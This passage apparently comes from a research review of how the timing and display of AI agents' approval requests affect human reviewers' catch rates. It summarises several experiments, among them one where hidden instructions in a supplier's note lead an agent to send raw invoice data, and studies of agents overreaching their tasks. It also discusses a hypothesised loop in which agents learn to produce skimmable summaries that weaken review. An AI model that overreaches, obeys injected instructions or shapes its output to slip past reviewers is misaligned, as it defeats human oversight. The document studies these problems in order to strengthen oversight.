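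Even so, these figures make the 50 cents assumed earlier for disturbing a busy reviewer look low. If the reviewer's time is worth 60 dollars an hour, ten minutes of recovery costs ten dollars. With the other invented prices unchanged, waiting until a reviewer is free to read would save money if the average wait was under about 11 minutes, instead of just under three. The half-hour wait in that example would still be too long.

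An approval request may also disrupt people more than these alerts did. McFarlane describes weak evidence, from experiments by Gillie and Broadbent (1989), that interruptions do more harm when they are complex or resemble the work they interrupt. A developer who stops changing a database to review a migration of the same database may therefore have more trouble resuming their own change.

But interrupted work isn't necessarily slower. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke had 48 people answer a set of office emails, some with interruptions and some without. The interrupted people finished the emails in less time, not counting the interruptions, and the quality was no worse, but they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort. The researchers concluded that people make up for interruptions by working faster.

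The session was too short to show whether people could keep this up for a whole day. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a schedule only by how much work reviewers complete. A team that did could wrongly conclude that frequent approval requests do no harm. If reviewers speed up the approvals as well as their own work, they may do it by checking less carefully. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured the quality of emails, not of approvals.

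### When AI assistants speak up

Recent experiments have studied these questions again with programming assistants that offer unprompted help. Their interruptions concern the developer's current work, unlike the news paragraphs in Adamczyk and Bailey's study, and the software can detect much more of the developer's activity than a microphone can.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, from 2025, Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers try three versions of an assistant. One responded only to prompts. Another also started conversations, based on activity in the code editor and the context of the task. The third did this too, but showed where in the code it was working and kept its messages near the relevant lines. Programmers worked more efficiently with the proactive versions than with the prompt-only one, but the proactive versions disrupted their work. Showing the assistant's presence and context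 reduced the disruption. This suggests that designers can make interruptions less disruptive without changing their timing. A reviewer who can see that an agent is approaching a migration will be less surprised by the request, and may need less time to reorient.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo et al., 2026) studied the timing of interruptions in everyday work. For five days, 15 professional developers used an assistant that offered suggestions about code quality inside their usual editor, and it made 229 interventions. Developers engaged with 52% of those that came at boundaries in the work, such as just after they had committed a change to the project's history. They dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, such as after they had declined an edit.

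This result agrees with the older work on breakpoints, and it comes from real projects in which software chose the moments. But the moments differed in more than timing. A developer who has just declined one of the assistant's edits may dismiss the next suggestion for a reason unrelated to being busy. A stronger test would send the same suggestions at random moments.

Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45 seconds on average to interpret a well-timed proactive suggestion and 101 seconds to interpret one they had asked for. They take this as a sign that the proactive suggestions fitted better with what the developers were thinking about. That is plausible for advice on code quality, which developers can ignore, but a shorter time on an approval request could also mean less checking.

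The older findings about how people respond to interruptions have therefore mostly held. Interrupting at a task boundary is still better than interrupting mid-task, and people still want some control over what interrupts them.

### What the experiments measured

Sorting the timing studies by outcome shows where the evidence is concentrated.

| Outcome | Studies with results on it |
|---|---|
| Annoyance, frustration, anxiety or stress | Adamczyk and Bailey; Iqbal and Bailey; Bailey and Konstan; Mark, Gudith and Klocke |
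| Time to react to the interruption or deal with it | McFarlane; Adamczyk and Bailey; Iqbal and Bailey; Kuo and colleagues |
| Progress on the main task, or return to it | McFarlane; Adamczyk and Bailey; Bailey and Konstan; Cutrell and colleagues; Iqbal and Horvitz; Mark, Gudith and Klocke; Pu and colleagues |
| Whether people engaged with the message | Kuo and colleagues |
| Accuracy of the answer to the interruption | McFarlane |

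These outcomes are reasonable for notifications, where the aim is to disrupt the main task as little as possible. But an approval request interrupts someone to get an answer, and the only accuracy results in the table come from matching coloured shapes, where the differences between methods were small once the number of attempts is taken into account.

The experiments support using breakpoints to reduce c, the disruption to the reviewer, but they provide almost no evidence about Q, the extra harm that gets through when the reviewer is busy. A breakpoint could reduce Q if a reviewer with less on their mind reads more carefully, or leave it unchanged if the reviewer is as eager to start the next paragraph as they were to finish the last one.

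How long a request should wait depends heavily on whether a breakpoint only reduces annoyance or also makes the reviewer more accurate. If the cost of an interruption falls in line with annoyance, it would be 36% lower at a breakpoint than at a bad moment. That would save 18 of the original 50 cents, which would justify holding a request for only nine seconds if each second of delay costs two cents. If the breakpoint also made the reviewer as accurate as one who isn't busy, it would save another three dollars of expected harm, justifying a wait of more than two and a half minutes. Sending planted proposals both in the middle of a task and at breakpoints could show which is true.

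## Experiments on whether a quick answer is a sound one

The breakpoint studies mostly measured how people felt and how soon they got back to work. *More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) instead measured how people responded to the interruption. In two experiments, people had to respond to a security message requesting permission, either in the middle of a task or at a quieter moment. This is probably the closest test so far of attention-based timing for approvals, because the researchers varied only the timing of a permission request.

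### Security warnings at busy and quiet moments

In the first experiment, 24 people lay in a brain scanner and answered requests like those Chrome shows when someone installs a browser extension. Each request listed the permissions the extension would receive. Participants had learned beforehand which permissions were malicious, and had to repeat a quiz until they classified all of them correctly. They were told to reject any request with a malicious permission and accept the rest, and had about seven seconds for each.

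Each participant answered 18 requests in each of three conditions. They went against their training 22.9% of the time when the request arrived while they were holding a seven-digit code in memory, 8.8% when it arrived just after they had recalled the code, and 7.4% when there was no code to remember. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Waiting a few seconds for the memory task to end therefore removed nearly all of the extra errors.

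The scans showed less activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in retrieving facts from long-term memory, while people were holding the code in mind. This may explain their additional errors, since people with a larger drop in activity also tended to make more of them.

If these error rates applied equally to harmful requests, the gap between free and busy reviewers would be 14 percentage points. With the invented figures used earlier (one proposal in a hundred is harmful and does 1,000 dollars of damage), Q would be 1.41 dollars. Adding 50 cents for the disturbance gives 1.91 dollars. If delay costs two cents a second, a request would be worth holding for about a minute and a half.

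The published error rates combine harmful requests that people accepted with harmless ones that they refused, so they don't measure exactly how often people caught harmful requests. The main statistical test also treats all 432 answers in each condition as independent, although they came from only 24 people. This overstates the certainty, but 99 errors against 38 is still a large gap. A bigger limitation is that participants only had to compare a request with a list they had just memorised, rather than work out what a migration would do.

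The second experiment was more realistic. Jenkins and colleagues worked with Google engineers and recruited 856 people online, supposedly to help build a video archive. Participants watched a 30-second video, summarised it on another website, waited while the site processed it and copied a code to get paid. At one of nine moments, they saw a request for permission to remove unwanted software and restore Chrome's settings.

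| When the message appeared | Share who ignored it |
|---|---|
| While a page was loading | 22% |
| While the site processed the video | 24% |
| Just after the video | 44% |
| When the first page loaded | 45% |
| On moving to the second website | 46% |
| On the way to closing the window | 74% |
| While typing the summary | 78% |
| During the video | 79% |
| While copying the payment code | 87% |

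People ignored the message less often at every quiet moment than at any busy one. They ignored it least when they had nothing to do but wait, and about twice as often at the boundaries between tasks. A scheduler might therefore do better to send a request while a developer waits for their own tests to run than just after they finish a section of a report. But the waits in the experiment lasted only six to ten seconds, which is too short to read a migration file.

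This experiment measured whether people responded, not whether they responded well. The researchers counted clicking "Dismiss" as paying attention because some people in a pilot test had dismissed the message on the reasonable suspicion that it was itself malware, but this meant that careless dismissals counted too. At quiet moments, people moved the pointer more slowly and strayed further from the direct path to the button, which is some indirect evidence that they were reading.

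The harm from ignoring an agent's request depends on what the agent does by default when the request times out. If it proceeds, 87% of actions could run without review at the worst of these moments.

### Interruptions during simple and complex decisions

The brain-scanner experiment gave people the same time in every condition, so it shows that timing matters but can't show whether faster answers were worse. Older experiments on business decisions measured both speed and accuracy. In *The Effects of Interruptions, Task Complexity, and Information Presentation* by Speier, Vessey and Valacich (2003), 136 students solved production-management problems on a computer. Half of them had to stop four times during each problem to find a figure for their "manager". The times below exclude the interruptions, and accuracy is a percentage of the best possible score.

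| Task | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Spot trends in the data | 73% in 56 seconds | 80% in 43 seconds |
| Look up and add figures | 74% in 166 seconds | 77% in 139 seconds |
| Rank warehouse sites by cost | 76% in 22 minutes | 70% in 22 minutes |
| Plan production of four products | 55% in 24 minutes | 44% in 30 minutes |

On the simple tasks, interrupted students were faster and at least as accurate, though the small gain in accuracy on looking up figures could be chance. Speier and colleagues explain this with the theory that interruptions raise stress and narrow attention. Narrower attention helps when only a few pieces of information matter, but hurts when a decision depends on many connected ones. The ranking task involved up to 30 pieces of information and 18 calculations.

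Time was a poor guide to quality on the complex tasks. Interrupted students ranked the sites less accurately than uninterrupted students in the same amount of time, and they planned production less accurately despite taking longer. A manager who tracked only time would have missed the problem in the site rankings and might have mistaken the slower production planning for care.

For approvals, these results apply most directly after the reviewer has started reading a request. Reviewing a migration is the complex task, and a request from another agent is the interruption. A scheduler that checks only whether the reviewer is busy with their own work could interrupt one review with another, so it should also count an open review as busy time.

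*The Influence of Task Interruption on Individual Decision Making* (Speier, Valacich and Vessey, 1999), an earlier paper, also scored the answers to the interruptions. It compared students who answered the manager's questions while solving complex problems with students who answered them in a separate batch. The interrupted students took 26% less time over the questions and were about as accurate. So batching didn't improve the answers, and a quick answer to a simple question can be sound.

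Students' answers got worse when Speier and colleagues raised the number of interruptions per complex problem from four to twelve. The average time spent on each question fell from 38 seconds to 21, and the average error score rose from 0.60 to 0.71. Students could click "OK" without trying to answer, and the researchers suggest that frequent interruptions left them unable or unwilling to think about the questions. This resembles approval fatigue, though it occurred within a single session and the questions were easy.

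The two papers shouldn't count as fully separate evidence. Their average times for the simple tasks are almost identical, at about 110 seconds without interruptions and 91 with them, which suggests that they report some of the same sessions.

### Drivers who have to take over

Research on automated cars deals with a more urgent version of the problem. The car drives itself until it meets something it can't handle, then alerts a distracted person to take over. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, put BMW employees in a driving simulator and had them play a game on a screen while the car drove at 120 kilometres an hour. After about 14 minutes, an alarm sounded and the car ahead swerved, revealing an accident in their lane. Drivers had five or seven seconds before they would hit it.

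Drivers with five seconds braked after 2.1 seconds on average and steered after 2.3. Those with seven seconds took a second longer to brake and 1.4 seconds longer to steer. The five-second group checked mirrors and blind spots less often, and three of its 15 drivers unnecessarily stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers given less warning decide faster but generally worse. The evidence that they decide worse is thin. The study measured how hard the car braked or turned, and the difference between the 15 drivers with five seconds of warning and the 13 with seven could easily be chance. The difference from people who had been driving the whole time was clearer. Even with seven seconds of warning, drivers who had lost track of the road during the game produced about three times the acceleration of manual drivers in the same situation.

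In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) combined 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that shorter warnings make takeovers worse. Drivers performed worse when they had been doing something else beforehand, especially if it drew on the same abilities as driving. By analogy, a developer who is writing a report may review a migration less well than one who is listening to music.

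Many of the studies can't show whether a quick response is a sound one because they measure only the time to the driver's first movement. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that their meta-analysis covered takeover time and not quality. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites three studies that found that reaction time alone is an inadequate guide to quality.

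In the newest review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cover 100 articles and report that drivers given more time to take control generally use more of it and take over better, up to a point. If the request comes much too early, drivers can mistake it for a false alarm. The seven seconds that many studies allow may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. Some drivers also take much longer than average to respond, so a limit based on the average is too short for them.

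Liang and colleagues propose setting the time limit for each situation by predicting how long the driver will take to respond and adding a buffer. In the studies they compared, drivers made their first deliberate movement after 2.65 seconds on average. The recommended limits left another six seconds after that, more than two-thirds of the total time.

Those seconds can't be converted into minutes of code review, but the same distinction applies. A timeout based on how soon reviewers open a request would leave out most of what they need the time for. An agent can usually stop before the migration, whereas a car at 120 kilometres an hour keeps moving towards the accident, so a developer who sets a five-minute limit on an approval often creates time pressure unnecessarily.

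### Time pressure and enforced pauses with AI advice

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far people making pathology assessments moved from their own judgement towards an AI's, with and without time pressure. The 28 participants in this comparison scored 0.48 on average without time pressure and 0.54 with it. The increase is modest, and relying more on the AI isn't always a mistake, since its advice may be right. But an approval request is itself advice to go ahead, so time pressure would probably make reviewers more likely to approve.

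People who felt more confident while using the AI's help also relied on it more, so asking reviewers how sure they are may fail to identify hurried approvals.

Other researchers now take for granted that time pressure makes people depend more on AI tools. *Offloading Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure this dependence, and tests it by giving 20 people one hour for a coding task and another 20 people four hours. It cites seven earlier studies on time pressure to argue that a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. Because the experiment assumes the effect in order to test the measure, it adds little independent evidence that the effect exists.

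If hurrying makes people rely on the AI, slowing them down seems like the remedy. One method is a cognitive forcing function, which interrupts automatic acceptance, for example by making people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also recommends simpler friction at critical points, such as an extra click.

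Forcing functions have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that they reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did when people made isolated decisions. But three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that the benefits often came with lower usability and satisfaction, which matters if annoyed users can switch the prompts off.

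Taking longer also doesn't ensure a better decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people decided whether to follow an AI's prediction, which came either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. Those who saw the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond, measured from when the full text had appeared, but their decisions were no more accurate overall.

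Making the check easier may work better than making people wait. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For the migration, a prompt showing the line that drops the old column would meet this condition, but a well-written paragraph on why the migration is safe would not, and it might take longer to read.

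### Whether overseeing agents wears reviewers down

The experiments so far have varied the conditions and treated the reviewer's abilities as fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that those abilities decline, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

One reason is that people who work with agents get less practice at doing the task and at questioning what they see. Agents also produce more material than anyone can read, so reviewers take shortcuts, such as trusting that the plan describes what the agent will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for the rare cases that need a person as the system does more by itself.

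Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a feedback loop that could arise if developers train agents on users' approvals. When a tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary, training treats the approval as success. The agent then produces more such summaries, which make careful review less likely. A scheduler that learns from approvals has the same problem, but here the agent itself learns from them. Mitchell and her co-authors present the loop as a possibility and report no experiment that has observed it in full.

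The experiments above support part of this argument. Distraction, frequent requests and time away from the task can all make people's responses worse within minutes. Gold's drivers performed worse after 15 minutes of automated driving than people who had been driving throughout.

But none of these experiments shows a lasting decline. The drivers had lost track of the road but still knew how to drive, and the people in the scanner recovered almost completely once they no longer had to remember the code. For longer-term effects, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but it doesn't measure whether someone who has approved agents' actions for a year catches fewer harmful ones.

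Given the experiments, some of their remedies also look stronger than others. The authors suggest monitoring whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and whether more complex work gets longer reviews. This would have flagged the students who rushed through twelve interruptions, but not those who ranked warehouse sites less accurately in the same time. Planting errors would check reviewers' accuracy more directly, and the authors propose that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining.

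### What better timing and displays can restore

The most optimistic reply to Mitchell and her co-authors is that people are still mostly able to scrutinize requests, but designers keep asking them to do it at bad moments. Jeff Jenkins, lead author of the security-warning study, says in BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings* that "you can mitigate this problem simply by finessing the timing of the warnings". His results support this for short warnings.

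The evidence that better displays help is weaker. In the 2003 experiment by Speier and colleagues, students who weren't interrupted ranked warehouse sites more accurately from tables (83%) than from graphs (68%). With interruptions, accuracy with tables fell to 68% and accuracy with graphs was 73%, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. In the driving experiments that Weaver and DeLucia combined, giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no measurable effect.

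*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that better tools are necessary but not enough. Explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reviewer's judgement, and still require critical thinking, which the authors expect to decline. The authors also want organisations to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

The disagreement is largely about whether reviewers still have the knowledge they need. Everyone scanned in Jenkins's study had just passed a quiz on which permissions were malicious, so a quiet moment only had to help them recall what they knew. A distracted developer who understands migrations may benefit in the same way, but one who has let agents write every migration for two years may have little to recall, however well the scheduler times the request.

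Researchers could distinguish these cases by sending planted harmful proposals to the same two groups of reviewers at quiet moments over many months. One group would only review, while the other would also keep doing some of the work by hand. If both groups caught equally many throughout, timing and displays would be the things to improve. If the group that only reviewed gradually caught fewer, no schedule could make up the difference, and those reviewers would need practice.

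## Experiments on people approving AI agents' actions

In 2026, researchers began running experiments in which people answer an agent's ordinary requests along with one or more that they should refuse. These experiments measure the catch rate directly.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced the classifier as the default for most subscribers, reports the largest experiment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

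The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The overlap that Anthropic reports gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had acted as a second check on whatever the classifier allowed, they would have caught six of its 116 misses and raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This estimate may be too low, since people might read more carefully if they saw only the commands a classifier had flagged as doubtful.

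Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused, so the comparison covers only the harmful commands they let through. The comparison also comes from the company that sells the classifier. In his blog post on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about the classifier's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

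The 13.6% figure is hard to apply to a developer's own database because the setting was artificial. The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and some may have thought that a destructive command in a test environment doesn't matter. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and found that how closely people scrutinise agents depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of an action. This suggests people would check more carefully when their own work was at stake. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were easier to recognise as dangerous than the migration would be. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but the experiment doesn't show how well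 they do it.

### Why testers caught less later on

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed flat. Claude Code users refuse 3% of ordinary permission prompts, which is close to the testers' later catch rate, so by then the testers may hardly have been distinguishing dangerous commands from routine ones.

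Session length alone may not explain the fall. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the command. If it appeared after a set amount of time, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more who clicked through quickly, because careful readers would have answered fewer by then and been counted as early.

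Even if the earlier prompts did cause the fall, the testers may have learned that the requests were harmless rather than become tired. Suppose a tester initially expects one request in ten to be dangerous, and gives this guess as much weight as ten observations. After 50 harmless requests, the tester should expect only one in 60 to be dangerous, and has less reason to read the next one. A break would help a tired reviewer but wouldn't change what a reviewer had learned about the agent, so holding a request until after lunch is useful only to the extent that fatigue is the cause. The vendor could have tested this by giving half of the testers a break just before the planted command.

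The testers' low catch rate at the start matters more than its later decline. Turan's simulated reviewer caught everything at first and never caught less than 20%, while the real testers were already below that early in the session. Even if a perfect schedule had kept them all at 17%, they would still have let through five in six dangerous commands.

### Rules that people write in advance

Another way to reduce prompts is to make decisions beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance, reading bank transactions or announcing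 the user's trip in public.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight and passing ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the person. People in the third group first wrote a policy by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

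| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time per person, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In Yan's adjusted estimate, the policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). However, 19 of the 35 people in the policy group joined after Yan had stopped random assignment and was adding people only to that group. Among the 94 people assigned at random, the gap was 25 points (9.8 to 40.2). This comparison is fairer, but it includes only 16 people from the policy group.

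The policies did badly mainly because they left most decisions for later, with people choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked all of the overreach and none of the required actions, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". When the decisions came up during the day, people approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. In 56 cases, people were prompted about an action that they had said minutes earlier the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of them.

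These rates don't show that writing a policy makes people more permissive. The other two groups saw all seven overreach actions, but people with policies saw only those that their own rules had sent back to them. Someone strongly opposed to an assistant reading private messages could choose "never", and the approval rate would then leave out their refusal. This can't fully account for the gap, though. The rules settled 46 overreach actions without a prompt, and even if people had seen and refused all 46, they would have approved 54% of the overreach, still more than the other groups. The rest could come from people feeling they had already set limits, the later recruits, chance or something else. Yan didn't ask people why they approved each action.

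Approving an overreach action also wasn't always a mistake. One such action was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which probably does little harm, and more than 80% of people in every group allowed it when asked.

The first two groups provide a better test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful, because Yan assigned people to them at random and both saw the same seven overreach actions. The group with automated review answered eight fewer routine prompts and were told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. They still approved slightly more of the overreach, though the difference is small enough to be chance. People spent only about two minutes on decisions, which gave them little time to tire, so fewer prompts could still help over a full working day.

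### More evidence and better-organised evidence

Showing people more information might lead them to refuse more requests, even if fewer prompts and advance rules don't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the filename is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

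The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each one of four displays. The first was a short description of the action, as in a conventional prompt. The second added the action's exact details, and the third also added the user's original instructions and a complete chronological log of earlier steps. The fourth, called a ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction and stated in one place that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. It didn't indicate whether the action broke the restriction. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful proposals, for a total of 960.

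| Display | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

With the full log, people took more than twice as long as with the short description, but they understood more and approved far fewer harmful proposals. They also refused a few more harmless ones.

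Organising the evidence had a smaller effect. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the 95% interval just excludes zero. They also understood more and approved fewer harmful proposals, but both differences could be chance. The adjusted rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 points lower with the ledger, with an interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. So the ledger probably saved time without making decisions worse, and it may have made them better. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 out of 30 with each display.

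The extra reading would be worth it at the invented prices used earlier, if the catch rates carried over. The ledger takes 17 seconds longer than the short description, which costs 62 cents in the reviewer's time and the agent's delay. The extra wrong refusals cost 29 cents. The reviewer also catches 31 percentage points more of the harmful proposals, which saves $3.08 per request.

But half of the proposals in the experiment were harmful, which gave people a strong reason to read them. Hossain and colleagues call for studies that vary how common violations are. The ledger's statements were also always correct. In a separate test, the software that would generate such statements detected 107 of 120 violations, so some real ledgers would leave out the relevant fact.

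An earlier study of displays, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It asked 12 people to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. A redesigned display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. People who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

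### Checks that miss the defect

People can also check an agent's work at length without finding the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had results for 71 of these defects, and participants fixed 28 of them.

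In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond the required automatic checks, such as running an example or asking the agent to look again. But only 35 cases produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five of those the person didn't recognise what it meant. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose it, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, people still rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

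These results count against a scheduler that relies on sensors, because neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably marked the cases in which people fixed the defect. Time was a better sign. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, and they paused their typing for more of that time. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect rather than checking more carefully. A scheduler would also learn how long someone spent only after the decision.

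Recent experience may also matter. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, the share of defects a reviewer catches could change sharply within minutes, even if calendar or microphone data indicated that they were equally free throughout.

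### What none of the experiments varied

None of these experiments timed requests according to what the reviewer was attending to. Yan's and Hossain's participants had no work besides the requests, so their results are closest to d_free, the catch rate of a reviewer who isn't busy. With the conventional prompt, Hossain's volunteers caught 45% of harmful proposals, near the 50% assumed earlier for a free reviewer. Even with the ledger, they missed about a quarter. Reviewers would still make these mistakes if a scheduler always sent requests at a quiet moment.

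Some researchers have varied the point in an agent's work at which people get involved. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), involving people while the agent carried out its steps improved accuracy, but involving them in planning could make a good plan worse. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model that places confirmations within a task according to the task's structure. Neither approach considers whether the reviewer is in the middle of a sentence or has just finished a section.

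Watching the agent continuously would avoid the question of when to ask for approval, but it also narrows attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on manipulative web pages were less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

*Calm Agent* (2026) recommends that the timing and prominence of an agent's requests reflect the cost of delay and the user's current activity, and names coordinating requests across several tasks as a key challenge. Evidence is missing on whether timing requests this way improves approval decisions.

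### An experiment on moment, stakes and reading time

An experiment could settle this by having professional developers work on a task of their own, such as fixing a bug, while an agent works on the same project and sends them approval requests. The developers would first take a quiz on recognising dangerous migrations, as Jenkins's participants did for browser permissions, so that later mistakes would be easier to attribute to inattention than to missing knowledge.

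The researchers would independently vary when a request arrives, what is at stake, and how long the developer has to read it. Software would randomly send each request either in the middle of an edit or at the next breakpoint. The same proposal would apply either to a disposable copy of a database, where wrongly approving it would cost the developer one dollar of a bonus, or to the production database, where it would cost 20 dollars. The prompt would have to state the stakes so that the developer could respond to them. An unanswered request would expire either 45 seconds or ten minutes after the developer opened it, and the agent would then stop. The clock would start at opening so that a slow response to the alert didn't use up reading time. The deadline for the developer's own task would also have to move back by the same amount, or few people would feel free to use the ten minutes.

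In ordinary work, these conditions often occur together. A breakpoint often brings spare time, and a high-stakes request may make people take longer whether or not it arrives at a breakpoint. Their effects would therefore be hard to separate using logs, but an experiment with all eight combinations could separate them. Each developer might answer 80 requests over several days, with one harmful proposal in each combination and the harmless ones spread evenly. Besides the catch rate, the researchers would record wrong refusals, the three parts of response latency, the time developers take to resume their own task, and their answers to a short question about what the action would change. They would give no feedback until the end, since discovering one mistake could make developers more careful with the next request.

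The sample would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 40%, researchers would need about 350 harmful proposals at each of the two moments, or roughly 90 developers with eight each. Testing whether a breakpoint's benefit is ten points larger with ten minutes to read than with 45 seconds would require about four times as many proposals. These calculations assume that all the answers are independent. Anthropic's 1,053 planted commands would have been enough for the simpler comparison if the company had randomly assigned half to arrive during other work and half at a pause.

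If breakpoints raised the catch rate only when developers had ten minutes to read, schedulers would have to look for long gaps. If reading time mattered but the moment of the request didn't, Q would be close to zero for differences in timing. Deferral could still spare people some annoyance, but removing short timeouts would do more to improve their decisions. High stakes might also make developers stop and read in the middle of an edit. If so, the agent should ask about the production database at once and hold its less important requests.

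One harmful proposal in ten is still far more than most reviewers see. A second group could receive only one in 80, to test whether the same schedule works when reviewers have little reason to expect harm. That group would need eight times as many developers to review the same number of harmful proposals.

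## Prototypes that ration or time agents' questions

Research groups have built parts of a system that could time approval requests around the reviewer's attention, though none of the experiments on approvals did this. Some prototypes set where in a task a check occurs or how many questions an agent may ask. Others change how visible a question is or identify which actions need a person.

### Placing checks within a task

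The model in *When Should Users Check?* is based on how people find an agent's mistakes. In a preliminary study, eight people supervised agents on everyday jobs such as booking hotels and editing images. They usually looked at the final result first. If it was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. An extra check partway through takes time but leaves fewer steps to search and redo.

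Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at step m) × (D + F + R + V(m − 1))

C is the time to check the result after step j, D is the time to inspect steps i + 1 to m, F is the time to explain the correction, and R is the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if all later checks are in the best places, so V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all j. The researchers leave F out when they solve the model because every error needs a correction wherever the checks are.

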